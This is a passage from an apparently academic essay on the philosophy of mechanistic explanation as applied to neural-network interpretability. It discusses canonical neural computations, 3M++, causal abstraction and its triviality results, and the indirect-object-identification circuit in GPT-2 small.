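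Olsson and colleagues found a head that both matches patterns and links words to their translations. The head uses one set of weights for everything it does, so it may be impossible to change one job without changing the other.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that interventionism doesn't effectively constrain which variables an explanation may use, an objection similar to her quarter-neuron objection to mechanists. She concludes that interventionism either gives no grounds for preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours explanations at too high a level. For example, suppose a variable equals 1 when something in the text favours "urs" and 0 when nothing does. The prediction depends on this variable very reliably, but citing it explains almost nothing. A causal standard that doesn't require finding the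 right parts therefore still requires finding the right variables.

### Neurons that differ in their parts and behave alike

Ross argues against Kaplan and Craver's claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Her counterexample starts with Hodgkin's 1948 experiments, in which he injected current into single crab neurons and sorted them into three classes by their response. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate when the current is weak, and their rate rises smoothly as the current grows. Class II neurons start only at a stronger current, and their rate then changes little. Class III neurons don't sustain firing.

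Researchers have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ enormously in their parts. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel. Ross asks why cells that differ this much share the same behaviour. Her answer goes in steps:

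1. Begin with detailed mathematical models of the various neurons. For class I cells, their variables fall into three groups: the membrane voltage, excitation variables that drive the voltage up, and recovery variables that bring it back down.
2. Excitation changes much faster than recovery, so replace it with the value it quickly approaches. Each model then has two variables.
3. Look at what happens to each model as the input current grows. Every class I model passes from rest to repeated firing through the same geometrical change. A resting state and an unstable state, both on a closed loop, merge and vanish, after which the neuron travels round the loop again and again.
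4. Apply a theorem that Ermentrout and Kopell published in 1986. It proves that a continuous transformation can turn any model in a large family with this feature into a single equation.

That equation is

$$\theta' = (1-\cos\theta) + (1+\cos\theta)\,r,$$

where $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, $r$ represents the input current, and one full turn of $\theta$ is one pulse. Class I behaviour follows from it in a few lines. Setting $x = \tan(\theta/2)$ gives $x' = x^2 + r$. If $r$ is negative, the neuron can settle at $x = -\sqrt{-r}$ and stay at rest. If $r$ is positive, $x$ always increases and a full turn takes a time of $\pi/\sqrt{r}$, so the firing rate is $\sqrt{r}/\pi$. The rate is close to zero when $r$ is just above zero, and it grows smoothly from there, doubling each time $r$ quadruples.

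Neither variable corresponds to a part of any neuron. The current comes from outside, and $\theta$ sums up the state of the whole cell. The equation only relates an input to a behaviour, so by Craver's standards it is a phenomenal model. Ross concedes that the equation alone could be seen as a mere description. She argues that it explains the shared behaviour when combined with the reduction that leads to it, because the reduction shows that the differences between the cells don't matter. She takes this form of explanation from Robert Batterman, who distinguishes why something happens in one system from why it happens across many different ones.

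Kaplan and Craver wrote in 2011 that finding a similar pattern in other systems is "merely suggestive" and does nothing to explain the original phenomenon. But the shared pattern is the phenomenon Ross wants to explain. A better reply for a mechanist is to accept Batterman's distinction between explaining why one system shows a pattern and explaining why many different systems show it. Ross agrees that a mechanistic model can do the first, by explaining why any single neuron belongs to class I.

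The other reply is that the equation describes the neurons' mechanisms abstractly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counts the order and rate of activities as part of a mechanism's organisation, and suggests that dynamical models can reveal it. As $\theta$ moves through rest, threshold, spike and recovery, particular channels open and close in each cell. Ross denies that $\theta$ maps onto any identifiable feature of this sort. She has a good case, since even Kaplan's lenient reading of 3M requires at least one variable that corresponds to an identifiable part. But the detailed models in the first step can meet that standard. The final equation leaves out the parts they include, and the theorem applies to real neurons only because those models describe them.

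Both of Batterman's questions apply to transformers. Some induction heads compare tokens and others seem to work with positions, yet both kinds continue "A B ... A" with "B". An explanation of why so many networks do this might reasonably leave out heads. But a circuit explanation is usually about how one network does it, and Ross allows a mechanistic answer to that question.

### A computation with many realisations

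Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues from operations that recur throughout the brain. The neuroscientists Carandini and Heeger proposed in 2012 that many neural responses come from a few standard computations, which the brain applies in many contexts. The best-known example is divisive normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the pooled input of a group of cells. In a simple form,

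$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j},$$

where $D_i$ is the input that drives cell $i$ and $\sigma$ is a constant. With $\sigma = 10$ and two cells driven at 8 and 2, the responses are 0.4 and 0.1. If the stimulus becomes ten times as strong, they rise only to about 0.73 and 0.18. The ratio between the cells is still four to one, and neither response can exceed 1.

Quite different biological arrangements can carry out the same computation. Chirimuuta concludes that examining the arrangement in a particular case adds little to the explanation. She explains the computation by its efficiency in coding information. She compares this explanation to evolutionary and optimality explanations elsewhere in biology, and holds that mechanists cannot treat it as a kind of mechanistic explanation.

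A mechanist can agree that efficiency explains why a brain would have such an operation, but point out that it doesn't explain how a given brain performs it. The equation also describes more of the mechanism than the argument suggests. Its variables stand for inputs to cells, and the sum stands for a property of a group of cells, which the first clause of 3M allows. It also predicts that removing the second cell's input would raise the first cell's response from 0.4 to 0.44. But the equation doesn't specify how the cells carry out the division, so it cannot predict the effect of a drug that disrupts one way of dividing and not another.

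### Pathways without activities

In *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, Psillos and Ioannidis use the word "mechanism" with fewer commitments. Their "truly minimal mechanism" is a causal pathway described in the language of a scientific theory. Scientists find one by looking for difference-making relations among the steps between a cause and its effect. For example, cell biologists, pathologists and molecular biologists all call apoptosis (a form of programmed cell death) a mechanism, and none of them needs a theory of what activities are. Psillos and Ioannidis therefore disagree with Glennan, who holds that activities manifest the powers of things and that a mechanistic explanation always characterises the activities and interactions of parts.

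Psillos and Ioannidis find a precedent in the dispute over gravity. Leibniz complained that gravity without an underlying mechanism would be "an unreasonable occult quality". Newton thought it enough that gravity exists, acts according to the laws he had given, and accounts for the motions of the planets and the sea. Even Huygens, who also wanted a mechanical cause, accepted that Newton's law was essentially correct for the planets. They conclude that a causal explanation can be adequate while questions about the nature of the causes remain open.

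Mechanists can accept almost all of this without giving up the activity claim. The dispute with Glennan is over whether activities are a basic metaphysical category, and dropping that category doesn't remove any information about what particular parts do. Biologists who explain apoptosis still say which enzymes cut which proteins, because the theoretical language of their field is full of such verbs. Newton is also a limited precedent, because although he had no mechanism for gravity, he had an exact law for how the force depends on mass and distance. Someone who knows only that an attention head matters has neither a mechanism nor a law.

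### 3M++, an intermediate standard

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, try to keep Kaplan and Craver's constraint while admitting much more abstract models. On the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, they side with Arnon Levy, who argued against Craver that a mechanism's elements can include aggregates such as ionic flows. Their version, 3M++, adds two criteria:

1. *Runnable abstraction.* The model must take the same kind of input as the real system and produce the behaviour of interest, including on inputs it has not met before. It should be as abstract as it can be while still doing this.
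2. *Transform similarity.* The kind of mathematical transformation that relates one individual's brain to another's must also be enough to relate the model to a brain.

The first criterion rules out models that are too coarse. A model of vision with one unit per brain area could hardly recognise an object from pixels. Requiring a model to handle new inputs also rules out models that only summarise existing data.

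The second deals with the fact that no two monkeys' brains match neuron for neuron. In the higher visual areas, researchers often assume that a weighted sum of one animal's neurons can reproduce a neuron in another:

$$n^T_i(x) = \sum_j a_{ji}\, n^S_j(x).$$

Here $n^T_i(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ in animal $T$ to image $x$, the $n^S_j(x)$ are responses in the corresponding area of animal $S$, and the weights $a_{ji}$ are the same for every image. If a linear map like this is needed to compare two monkeys, then it is also acceptable for comparing a monkey with a model. If stricter maps turn out to be enough for monkeys, the model must meet the stricter standard too. Cao and Yamins treat linear maps as provisional because no experiment had yet collected enough data to show whether stricter maps are enough. Some evidence supports using linear maps. When they are used to compare visual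 areas, the intermediate area V4 in one animal resembles V4 in another animal more than it resembles IT, a later area, in the same animal.

Together the criteria exclude some very accurate models. A network with one enormous layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes, but its units don't correspond to a succession of brain areas. A seven-layer network that reproduces how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs also fails the criteria, because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell.

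Cao and Yamins's main positive case is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every place in an image, layer after layer. Researchers trained such networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, then compared their layers with the areas the brain uses to recognise objects. Late layers best predicted responses in IT, intermediate layers best predicted those in V4, and early layers matched early areas such as V1. The researchers used brain recordings to fit only the linear maps between network and brain, not the networks' own weights.

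In IT the networks accounted for about 50% of the variation in neurons' responses, a correlation of about 0.7. One monkey doesn't predict another perfectly either, and Cao and Yamins cite unpublished work for a correlation of about 0.8 between animals. Adjusting for this, they say the networks account for about 87% of the variation. They don't spell out the calculation, and dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives about 0.88, which is 77% of the variation. Either figure leaves a gap, and they accept that closing it will probably require features the networks lacked, such as feedback connections.

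3M++ requires more than the variable claim, because the model's units must correspond to components of the target and the whole model must run. It requires less than the activity claim, since nobody has to say what a unit is for. In a convolutional network, each unit takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function, and that can be the whole account of its activity. Cao and Yamins doubt that brains always have a level at which simple subfunctions combine intuitively to produce the behaviour. They think an explanatory model must also be intelligible, but they treat this as a separate requirement.

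Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) are stricter about the current evidence. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, they use the two criteria to judge language networks as models of human language, and find that current networks don't yet meet them. They argue that such networks can still provide how-possibly explanations, for instance by showing that a system can learn a grammatical pattern without a constraint linguists considered necessary.

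### When the network is the target

In all these cases, the network is the explanatory model and the brain or human speaker is the target. In circuit research, the network is instead the target, and the circuit is the model. Both criteria still apply, but less strongly.

An investigator can run a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. As in the study of vision, this guards against leaving out too much. But a convolutional network that predicts a monkey's neurons is impressive because nobody built it by copying the monkey's brain. A circuit, by contrast, consists of the transformer's own components and weights, so it can run whether or not anyone understands it. A closer equivalent to the vision case would be to write a separate program for each node's supposed job, substitute these programs for the nodes, and see whether the predictions stay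 the same.

Transform similarity adds little when the target is one network, since there are no individual differences to allow for. It becomes useful when a claim covers a population, such as all networks of one design trained from different random starting weights. Cao and Yamins warn that linear maps can mix units, so they need not preserve V1's edge-detecting cells or the proportion of IT neurons that respond to faces. In the same way, two transformers could match under a linear map even if no head in one does the same job as any head in the other. Such a match would support claims about what groups of heads jointly write to the residual stream, but not claims about single heads.

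### A circuit whose nodes have no known job

Suppose an automated search finds a circuit of twelve attention heads that continues "A B ... A" with B. Ablating any one of the heads lowers the logit of B, and the twelve can reproduce the prediction without the rest of the network, but nobody knows what any of them does.

By interventionist standards, this diagram explains something, because it shows what would happen if a head were missing. It would explain more if it also showed how the logit varies with a head's output, and which changes to the text would change that output.

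A circuit diagram, together with the heads' weights, easily meets the first three of Woodward's conditions for a model of a mechanism. A head's weights are an exact rule for turning inputs into outputs. The rule holds however one changes the inputs, and an investigator can edit it without changing the other heads. The fourth condition is that the model must let us *see how* the output will vary. If running the circuit on a computer counts as seeing, the diagram and weights meet this condition too, even if no one has discovered what any part does. If a person must be able to follow the reasoning, the condition requires something close to the activity claim.

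Ross's argument does not support the diagram, because her explanation omits the components and shows why they don't matter, while the diagram omits only what happens inside them. Her argument would require showing that many different networks reduce to one simple description. Chirimuuta's argument requires knowing which computation the system performs, so that one can ask why it is a good one, but the diagram does not specify a computation.

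The diagram traces a causal pathway, as Psillos and Ioannidis require. It is less clear that it describes the pathway in theoretical language, since a label like "Layer 9, head 6" only gives a component's location. Interpretability has few terms as well established as those of cell biology, and one of them, "induction head", already describes what the head does.

The circuit meets 3M++, the most generous standard, because it runs and its nodes correspond perfectly to components of the network. The entire network, taken as a model of itself, would meet both requirements equally well. The preference for abstraction is the only reason to choose the twelve heads over the whole network, and it applies because they are fewer, whether or not anyone can say what they do. Cao and Yamins would still require the diagram to be intelligible before it counted as an explanation.

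## When is a causal mapping exact, and when is it trivial?

The variable claim commits researchers to an algorithm, unlike a diagram of twelve attention heads whose functions are unknown. Researchers test the claim with causal abstraction, which doesn't require them to list the parts or say what any part does. If a match between an algorithm and a network is enough to explain a behaviour, the mechanists are asking for more than an explanation needs.

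### Interchange interventions

The general theory is older than its use on language networks, and researchers have also applied it to weather patterns, brains and epidemics. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) adapts it to interpretability by treating both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables, where a rule computes each variable's value from other variables. The algorithm may have three variables and the network millions.

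The central experiment is the interchange intervention. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Choose a variable $V$ in the algorithm, and the set of network units $\Pi(V)$ that supposedly corresponds to it.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of $V$. Then run it on the base with $V$ fixed at that value.
3. Run the network on the source and save the state of $\Pi(V)$. Then run it on the base with the saved state inserted.
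4. Compare the two outputs.

On the network's side this is activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a prediction, taken from the algorithm, of what the patch should do. The mapping is exact if the prediction is right every time:

$$A(b;\, V \leftarrow s) = \kappa\big(N(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and source } s.$$

Here $A$ and $N$ are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on the base after the swap. The function $\kappa$ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for instance by picking the token with the highest logit.

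Large networks rarely pass every test. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore measured interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions where the network's output matches the causal model's. With $n$ possible inputs there are $n^2$ ordered pairs for each variable, so investigators usually test a random sample. The score depends on how they draw the sample. If the base and the source were always the same input, the swap would change nothing, and the score would be the network's ordinary accuracy.

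### A correct network that fails the test

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical "and": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two internal units,

$$u_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" if $u_1 + u_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 0 for the input (0,0), 0.5 for (1,0), 0.55 for (0,1) and 1.05 for (1,1), so the network is right on all four inputs.

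The algorithm copies $x_1$ into a variable $V_1$ and $x_2$ into $V_2$, then outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose $V_1$ corresponds to $u_1$ and $V_2$ to $u_2$. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interchange interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

The disagreements all occur where the algorithm outputs "true". These are the four such cases when the experimenter swaps $u_1$:

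| Source | Base | $u_1$, from the source | $u_2$, from the base | Sum | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | false |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | false |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | false |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |

Swapping $u_2$ also gives three more failures. The main weights, 0.45 and 0.5, add up to only 0.95, which is below the threshold. The network gets (1,1) right because each unit also receives 0.05 from the *other* input, and both contributions are needed to pass the threshold. An explanation on which $u_1$ carries the first input and $u_2$ the second would be false, even though it predicts every output correctly.

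A score of 81.25% also overstates how well the network matches the algorithm. The algorithm outputs "false" in 24 of the 32 tests, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. In the eight tests where the algorithm outputs "true", the network agrees only twice, and both times the base and the source are the same input.

No input produces $u_1 = 0.45$ together with $u_2 = 0.5$, but the test needs such combinations. Each value of $u_1$ comes from exactly one input, so the only combinations that do occur are those where the base and the source are the same input. Someone might still object that these failures don't matter. Craver and colleagues' matching condition reflects a similar worry about experiments that push a component outside its normal range, but here each unit has a value that it takes on some ordinary input, and only the combination is new.

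A single training step on one failed intervention increased the network's interchange accuracy to 100%. The step raised the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowered the threshold to about 0.95, and left the behaviour on the four inputs unchanged.

The original failure also depends on which mapping one tests. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ are different weighted sums of the inputs, one can solve for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and map $V_1$ and $V_2$ to the recovered values instead. To swap $V_1$, one works out $x_1$ from the source and $x_2$ from the base, then gives the units the values they would have on that combined input. The network is right on every input, so it now passes all 32 tests without retraining. But about its internal structure, the tests now show only that both inputs can be recovered from the units.

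### Groups of neurons and rotated subspaces

The theory does not require each variable to have its own unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task called hierarchical equality as its main example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm records whether the first pair matches in an intermediate variable $B_1$ and whether the second pair matches in another, $B_2$, then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

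One can build a network by hand in which $B_1$ corresponds to two neurons. The first computes $x_1 - x_2$, the second computes $x_2 - x_1$, and both replace negative results with zero. The inputs 3 and 1 give the values 2 and 0, while 3 and 3 give 0 and 0. The two inputs match exactly when the two neurons have equal values. Neither neuron alone is enough to tell whether the inputs match, because the first is also zero for 1 and 3, and the second is also zero for 3 and 1.

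Training seldom produces a network this tidy. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier research on a network that had learned the task. The researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the variables, but they did find a match after rotating the space of a layer's activity, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions in that space. Such a set of directions, called a subspace, need not line up with any neuron.

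To swap a subspace, the experimenter converts the neurons' values into the new coordinates, swaps only the coordinates for the chosen variable, and converts back. Suppose the variable is the sum of two neurons, and the remaining coordinate is their difference. If the base gives (3, 1) and the source gives (1, 1), the swap keeps the base's difference of 2 and takes the source's sum of 2, which gives (2, 0). The second neuron is now 0 even though it was 1 in both runs, which could not happen if the experimenter swapped whole neurons.

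### Is a subspace a part, and does it have an activity?

On the permissive view of parts, a direction in the residual stream counts as a part. A subspace also has some of the independence that Woodward requires, since an experimenter can change one subspace while holding the others fixed. It fits Glennan's standard poorly, because nobody can take a direction out of a layer and study it elsewhere. Under 3M, a subspace's value is more naturally a property of several components than a component.

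Activities are a bigger problem. In the algorithm, $B_1$ has a rule that takes two objects and returns "true" if they match. An exact mapping shows that the subspace behaves as this rule requires, but the subspace only holds the result. The residual stream does no computation, so the comparison happens in the heads and MLP layers that write to it, which the mapping need not include. Even if it did include them, the rule specifies only the correct output for each input, not how to compute it, a gap also seen in GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic heads.

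An artificial example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much a causal mapping can differ from the parts that produce the output. A small system for hierarchical equality has two intermediate units. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on the output.

We can recode the system by setting $B_1$ to $D_1$ and making $B_2$ "true" when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. If the first pair matches, the final answer is "true" exactly when the second pair matches too. If the first pair doesn't match, the final answer is "true" exactly when the second pair doesn't match either. In both cases, $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree exactly when the second pair matches, so $B_2$ has the value the algorithm gives it.

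Under this recoding, the system implements the two-step algorithm exactly, but to set $B_1$ an experimenter has to replace the rule that determines $D_2$'s value. The variable claim is true of the recoded system, even though ablating $D_1$ changes nothing and no unit compares two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people will deny that such a system really uses the algorithm.

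### Matching any network to any algorithm

The example raises the question of how much recoding to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit at all, the variable claim becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
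2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language networks. The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail in theory, because some networks have tokens that they can never rank highest, but this seems to be rare in practice.

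The network for "and" illustrates the proof. We number its four inputs so that (0,0) is 1, (0,1) is 2, (1,0) is 3 and (1,1) is 4. We then recode the internal states so that input 1 gives the coordinates (1,1), input 2 gives (2,2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input. We assign the algorithm's variable $V_1$ to the first coordinate and leave the second unused.

Swapping the first coordinate, with input 3 as the source and input 2 as the base, gives (3,2). No input produces this point, so the recoding can map it back to any internal state not already in use. The point also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output. Here the algorithm takes a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base and outputs "true". We can therefore map (3,2) to an internal state that makes the network output "true", such as $u_1 = u_2 = 0.6$. Matching the algorithm's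 output in this way at every mixed point gives an interchange accuracy of 100%.

The recoding is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. A different algorithm fits equally well, one that computes logical "and" by checking whether the inputs are equal and then whether the first input is 1. Under that algorithm, the same swap should give "false", because the source's inputs differ. If we let (3,2) stand for a state that makes the network output "false", the network matches this algorithm too, even though the two algorithms make opposite predictions about the same test.

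The full proof uses real-valued coordinates in place of the numbers 1 to 4. Inputs and repeated swaps can produce only countably many states, while uncountably many states lead to any given output, so the recoding always has an unused state available.

### Flexible maps in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and scored them on new interventions. Identity maps leave the neurons as they are. Linear maps rotate or reflect the space. Non-linear maps are small neural networks that can also run backwards.

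A three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer was trained on hierarchical equality and reached over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy for the two-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two equalities are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

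Two candidate algorithms for a related task always give the same answer. One computes "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)", and the other computes "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)". With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, especially in later layers, where the first scored close to 50%. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly. Méloux and colleagues had already shown that several algorithms can match one small network.

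The larger experiment used Pythia, a family of language networks, at sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the network should predict "Juana" after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. Only the two names count as answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

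Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained networks of every size. The 410-million-parameter network began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage. Simpler non-linear maps reached similar scores as training went on. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained network, and their scores roughly followed the network's performance on the task.

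The results on untrained networks go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. They also can't be cases of exact abstraction, because when the base and the source are the same input, converting the state to new coordinates and back changes nothing, and an untrained network gives its usual unreliable answer. Randomly drawn pairs hardly ever include this case, but investigators could catch the error by also testing the network without a swap. That check would not help with a network that has learned the task, which is what matters for most explanations.

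Flexible maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the whole first object and computes everything else in a single step, and all three kinds of map scored about 50% on it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map to only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million examples, it never scored above 55%, even on the examples used for fitting. The map was probably too small to hold the enormous lookup table that the proof describes.

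### Is control enough?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that a system must also divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the computation's structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that causal abstraction, which looked like an exact version of his reply, doesn't avoid triviality unless something limits the mapping.

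This is a serious difficulty for the view that a causally significant mapping is enough. In its strong form, the view requires the mapping to preserve causal relations under intervention. Unrestricted maps meet this requirement for every algorithm that gives the right answers, so learning that a network matches one of these algorithms adds nothing to learning that it performs the task. The difficulty is an extreme case of the variables problem that Franklin-Hall raised for interventionism.

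Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result and keep the permissive definition of implementation. They argue that nothing is missing on a minimal interventionist view, because the mapping gives perfect control over the network and answers every what-if question that arises from the algorithm. They find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for when explaining one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

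The lookup table for "and" gives control over the network's output, but it also suggests why one might ask for more than control. To use the table, someone must already know what the algorithm would output, and then insert a state that produces that output. Anyone who knows which internal states lead to "true" and which to "false" can do this without knowing how the network gets from its inputs to its answer.

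Geiger, Harding and Icard think a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation. The choice of mapping matters because people usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most research on causal abstraction does. This rules out the proof's lookup table. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones much better than non-linear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this impression into a formal argument, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Linearity alone also doesn't prevent an uninformative match, since the recoding that recovered $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the network for "and" was linear, though not a rotation.

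Linear maps may also miss real structure. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no linear map could separate two positions of the same symbol. The evidence is less clear for large language models. Studies have found that these models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Sutter and colleagues cite this as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the same encoding as linear but multi-dimensional, since a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle. They knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a truly non-linear form.

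The best reason to require linearity is that later components can easily use information in this form, because an attention head's weight matrices can read a direction directly. This reason is about the components that do the reading, so the restriction depends on assumptions about parts, even if the finished explanation never names one. It doesn't require the explanation to identify what those parts do, because many different operations could read the same direction.

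### Requiring the map to generalise

Another reply is to make the test stricter. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues scored maps on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter network. On the trained network, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

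This is the most encouraging result for a defender of causal mappings, because it separates the two networks without ruling out non-linear encoding. But it covers only one algorithm and one size of network, and failing to find a map doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody has shown that new names would separate two algorithms that both fit a trained network, which is the harder problem.

Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise generalisation most. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the judgements, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. They cite Huang and colleagues, who studied language networks that judge whether a price lies between two others. Using only linear maps, Huang and colleagues could help predict whether a network would still be right when an incidental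 detail of the question, such as the currency, changed.

To test whether a map generalises, we need a claim about which differences between inputs shouldn't matter, but we don't need to identify parts. Testing with new names makes sense only because the variable is supposed to record the order of the names, whatever they are. A map that passes is good evidence that something in the network records the order in a stable way, but it doesn't show which heads detect the order, or how.

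### Requiring a map that the network can use

The third reply is to accept a mapping only if the network itself uses the variable in the form that the map picks out. This would rule out the lookup table, where the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only displays it. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly say that explanations should use vehicles "native to how the system works", where a vehicle is whatever in the system carries a piece of information. They don't give a test for this, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

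They give three conditions for saying that something represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. In the recoded "and" network, every coordinate carries complete information about the input, so the information condition is easy to meet. The use condition is the one that matters. In the artificial system above, $D_1$ fails this condition because nothing reads it. A direction in the residual stream would meet it if a later head's weights respond to that direction and the head's output affects the prediction.

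Checking this means finding the components that write the variable and those that read it. Of the three replies, this one most clearly restores a requirement about parts, since a mapping that meets it must include particular components with causal relations among them, much as 3M requires. It is still weaker than the activity claim, because an investigator could establish that one head writes a direction and another reads it without knowing whether the first head compares tokens, copies a position or does something else.

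Cao and Yamins's rule for comparing brains suggests a way to choose which maps to allow without naming components. One could train the same transformer from several random starting points, find the simplest kind of map that relates one network's variables to another's, and allow only that kind between a network and an algorithm. This would replace an assumption about linearity with a measurement. However, the measurement would apply only to what the networks have in common, and a network that had learned an unusual method might need a map that the rule forbids.

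## What shows that a component performs a definite activity?

Finding out what an attention head does takes different experiments from finding out that it matters. The classic attempt to do both is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small, a network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The network is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still refer to this circuit when they discuss what heads do.

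On 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

### Seven classes of head

Wang and colleagues proposed a simple algorithm: find all the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They attributed its steps to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the example, the heads work like this:

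1. At "went", *previous-token heads* record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write down its position. *Induction heads* do the same job by another route. They attend to "went", because of the record there, and their output also indicates where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. What they write changes the queries of the name movers.
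4. *Name-mover heads*, also at "to", attend to earlier names and copy what they attend to. The signal steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".
5. *Negative name-mover heads* attend to names too, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The seventh class, the backup name movers, takes over when someone ablates the name movers.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues invented path patching. They ran the network on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the copy, but only along routes that reach a chosen receiver without passing through another head. The receiver could be the logits or the queries of some later heads. A sharp drop in Mary's lead showed that the receiver was getting something important from that head, but not what it was, so each class of heads needed further tests.

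| Class | Evidence that the heads matter | Evidence of what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Patching their route to the logits shrinks the lead | They attend mostly to the right name and copy nearly any name |
| Negative name movers | The same patch increases the lead | They push down nearly any name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | Patching their route to the name movers' queries shrinks the lead | After the patch, name movers attend more to the first "John" |
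| Duplicate-token heads | Patching their route to the S-inhibition heads' values shrinks the lead | On random tokens, they attend to earlier copies of the current token |
| Induction heads | The same patch shrinks the lead | On repeated random tokens, they match prefixes and copy |
| Previous-token heads | Patching their route to the induction heads' keys shrinks the lead | On random tokens, they attend to the preceding token |

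The evidence in the right-hand column is much stronger for some classes of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers in several ways. For the duplicate-token heads, they had only attention patterns and one patching experiment. They wrote that they had not had time to check whether these heads' query and key weights detect repeats, or whether their value and output weights copy positions.

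The account also leaves out the MLP layers, so it doesn't describe part of the circuit's computation. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them turned the lead of 3.56 into a deficit of 1.1.

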